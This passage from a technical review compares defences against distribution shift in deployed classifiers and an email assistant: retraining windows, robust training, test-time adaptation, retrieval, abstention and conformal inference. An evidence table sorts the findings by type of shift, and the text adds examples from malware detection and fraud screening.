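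Attackers can also target the adaptation itself. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) found that a detector adapted to new malware every month remained vulnerable to deliberately altered files. Training it against one type of alteration did not protect it against another.

### Which defence suits which shift

The table summarises the evidence for each kind of shift. "Theory" marks a mathematical argument without a matching experiment, and "untested" means that no study discussed here tested that defence against that shift. Broad pretraining has no column because the evidence on it covers only gradual shift.

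| Shift | Short windows | Robust training | Test-time adaptation | Retrieval | Abstention | Adaptive conformal inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Helps: Madaan and colleagues | No consistent gain: Yao and colleagues | Helps with resets: Press and colleagues | Helps with facts: *WikiBigEdit* | Untested outside malware | Theory: average error rate stays on target |
| Abrupt | Helps after a delay: Dasari | Untested | Helps with resets: Press and colleagues | Helps when single facts change: *WikiBigEdit* | Untested | Worked in the 2008 crisis: Gibbs and Candès |
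| Recurring | Helps a little: Dasari | Theory: helps if the future mixes past periods | Untested | Untested | Untested | Depends on delay in simulations: El Halabi and Brandt |
| Adversarial | Helps: Berruz Chungata and colleagues; may still decline: Herzog and colleagues | Protects only against the attack in training: Li, Akil and Bertino | Untested | Untested | Mixed: Herzog and colleagues | Theory: average guarantee still holds |
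| Self-caused | Theory: settles if the model's influence is weak | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Theory: average guarantee still holds |
| Rare and catastrophic | Cannot prevent the first failure | Untested | Untested | Untested | Theory: asking a reliable mentor can prevent it, Plaut and colleagues | No protection, because the guarantee covers only averages |

None of these studies gave every defence the same total budget. Herzog and colleagues equalised the number of labels, and *WikiBigEdit* compared fine-tuning and editing at the same running cost. A company deciding between a search system and more frequent retraining would have to add up its own computing, labelling and staff costs.

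### Defences that work together

A fast, approximate defence can cover the gap before a retrained version is ready. *FARM* (2026) describes a malware classifier that learns a new family from a few examples, then retrains fully once it has collected at least 100. On families it had not seen before, the quick method reached an average F1 of 85, and retraining raised it to 94. For fraud, *FraudFox* (2026) proposes a quick adjustment that reweights several existing classifiers as confirmed cases come in. Both methods still need some labels.

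Abstention needs no labels at the moment of decision. If the card company's input alarm goes off on Monday and the next version is due on Thursday, the company could lower the level of uncertainty at which it sends payments to investigators until then. This would probably still miss some errors. In Herzog and colleagues' main test, the 400 most uncertain apps made up about 12 percent of each month's arrivals but contained at most 31 percent of the detector's errors on average.

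The investigators' answers can also train the next version. *DRMD* (2025) notes that the methods for choosing which files to hold back and which to label are so similar that a method for one can often be used for the other. But a company that labels only uncertain cases will never learn about its model's confident mistakes, so it should also check some payments at random.

Retrieval and retraining suit different kinds of change. If a shop adds its new returns policy to the documents its email assistant searches, the assistant can use the policy in its next reply. If customers start asking for something the assistant has never handled, such as help with an unfamiliar repair process, adding a single fact may not be enough, and retraining may be the better remedy.

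Test-time adaptation works well with short windows if each reset restores weights that have passed a release check. The model can still diverge from the tested version between resets, so the team should test it at both the start and the end of a typical stretch of adaptation.
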